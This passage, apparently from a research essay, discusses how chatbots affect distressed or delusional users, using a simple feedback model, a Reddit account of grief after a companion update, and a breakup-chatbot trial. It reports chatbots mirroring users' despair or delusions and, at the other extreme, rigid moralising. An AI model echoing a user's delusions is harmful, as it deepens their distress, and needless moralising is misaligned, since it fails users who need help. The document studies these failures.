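A chatbot can also damp too strongly. Deng and colleagues found rigid moralising among the failures, as well as replies too weak to set a boundary. Blunt contradiction might even strengthen a delusion, if the user takes it as proof that someone has silenced the chatbot or it has joined the plot. In the loop model, such a user has a negative sensitivity to correction, so stronger correction makes the delusion stronger. An audit that awards points for pushback would still rate a chatbot that corrects more strongly as safer.

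Making a chatbot suddenly colder carries a different risk. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had relied on one companion for over a year and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it. An update made it less warm and more distant. The user knew it was not human but still felt rejected and manipulated, grieved for it, and stopped using it. This is one person's account, though it fits the reaction of Replika users when the app removed erotic role-play. Press reports cited by Kirgis and colleagues also describe a backlash against GPT-5's colder replies and OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back, so a correction that users dislike may not last.

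In the two-equation model, a safeguard can improve damping and still leave a user worse off. If an update halves the example chatbot's mirroring but keeps its baseline soothing, at −0.5, the user settles 0.54 units below ordinary distress instead of 0.94. The user loses some comfort but recovers faster from shocks. If the update also makes the tone cold, with a baseline of +0.5, the user settles 0.54 units above ordinary distress. Mirroring and warmth are separate settings, so a developer can reduce mirroring without removing warmth.

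The model provides little support for changing the chatbot's tone gradually as a precaution for users who are already attached, because they end up at the same level however slowly the tone changes. A gradual change would help only if people react to the change itself as well as to the new tone, and the grief in the Reddit account suggests that some do.

Some evidence from real people suggests that a chatbot can disagree with a distressed user without making things worse. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either a survey followed by one chatbot session or the survey alone. The chatbot helped people reinterpret what had happened, a technique called cognitive reappraisal, so it worked against their gloomy beliefs instead of mirroring them. Distress fell more in the chatbot group, and a smaller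 advantage of 2.9 points on the distress scale remained a month later among those who had completed the session.

The trial did not include an ordinary chatbot, so the benefit may have come from having anything to talk to. People who volunteer for help with a breakup are also more open to another view than someone with a delusion. Menzel and colleagues call for a comparison with an active alternative. The most useful alternative would be the same model with a one-line instruction to be kind and not to echo the user's despair.
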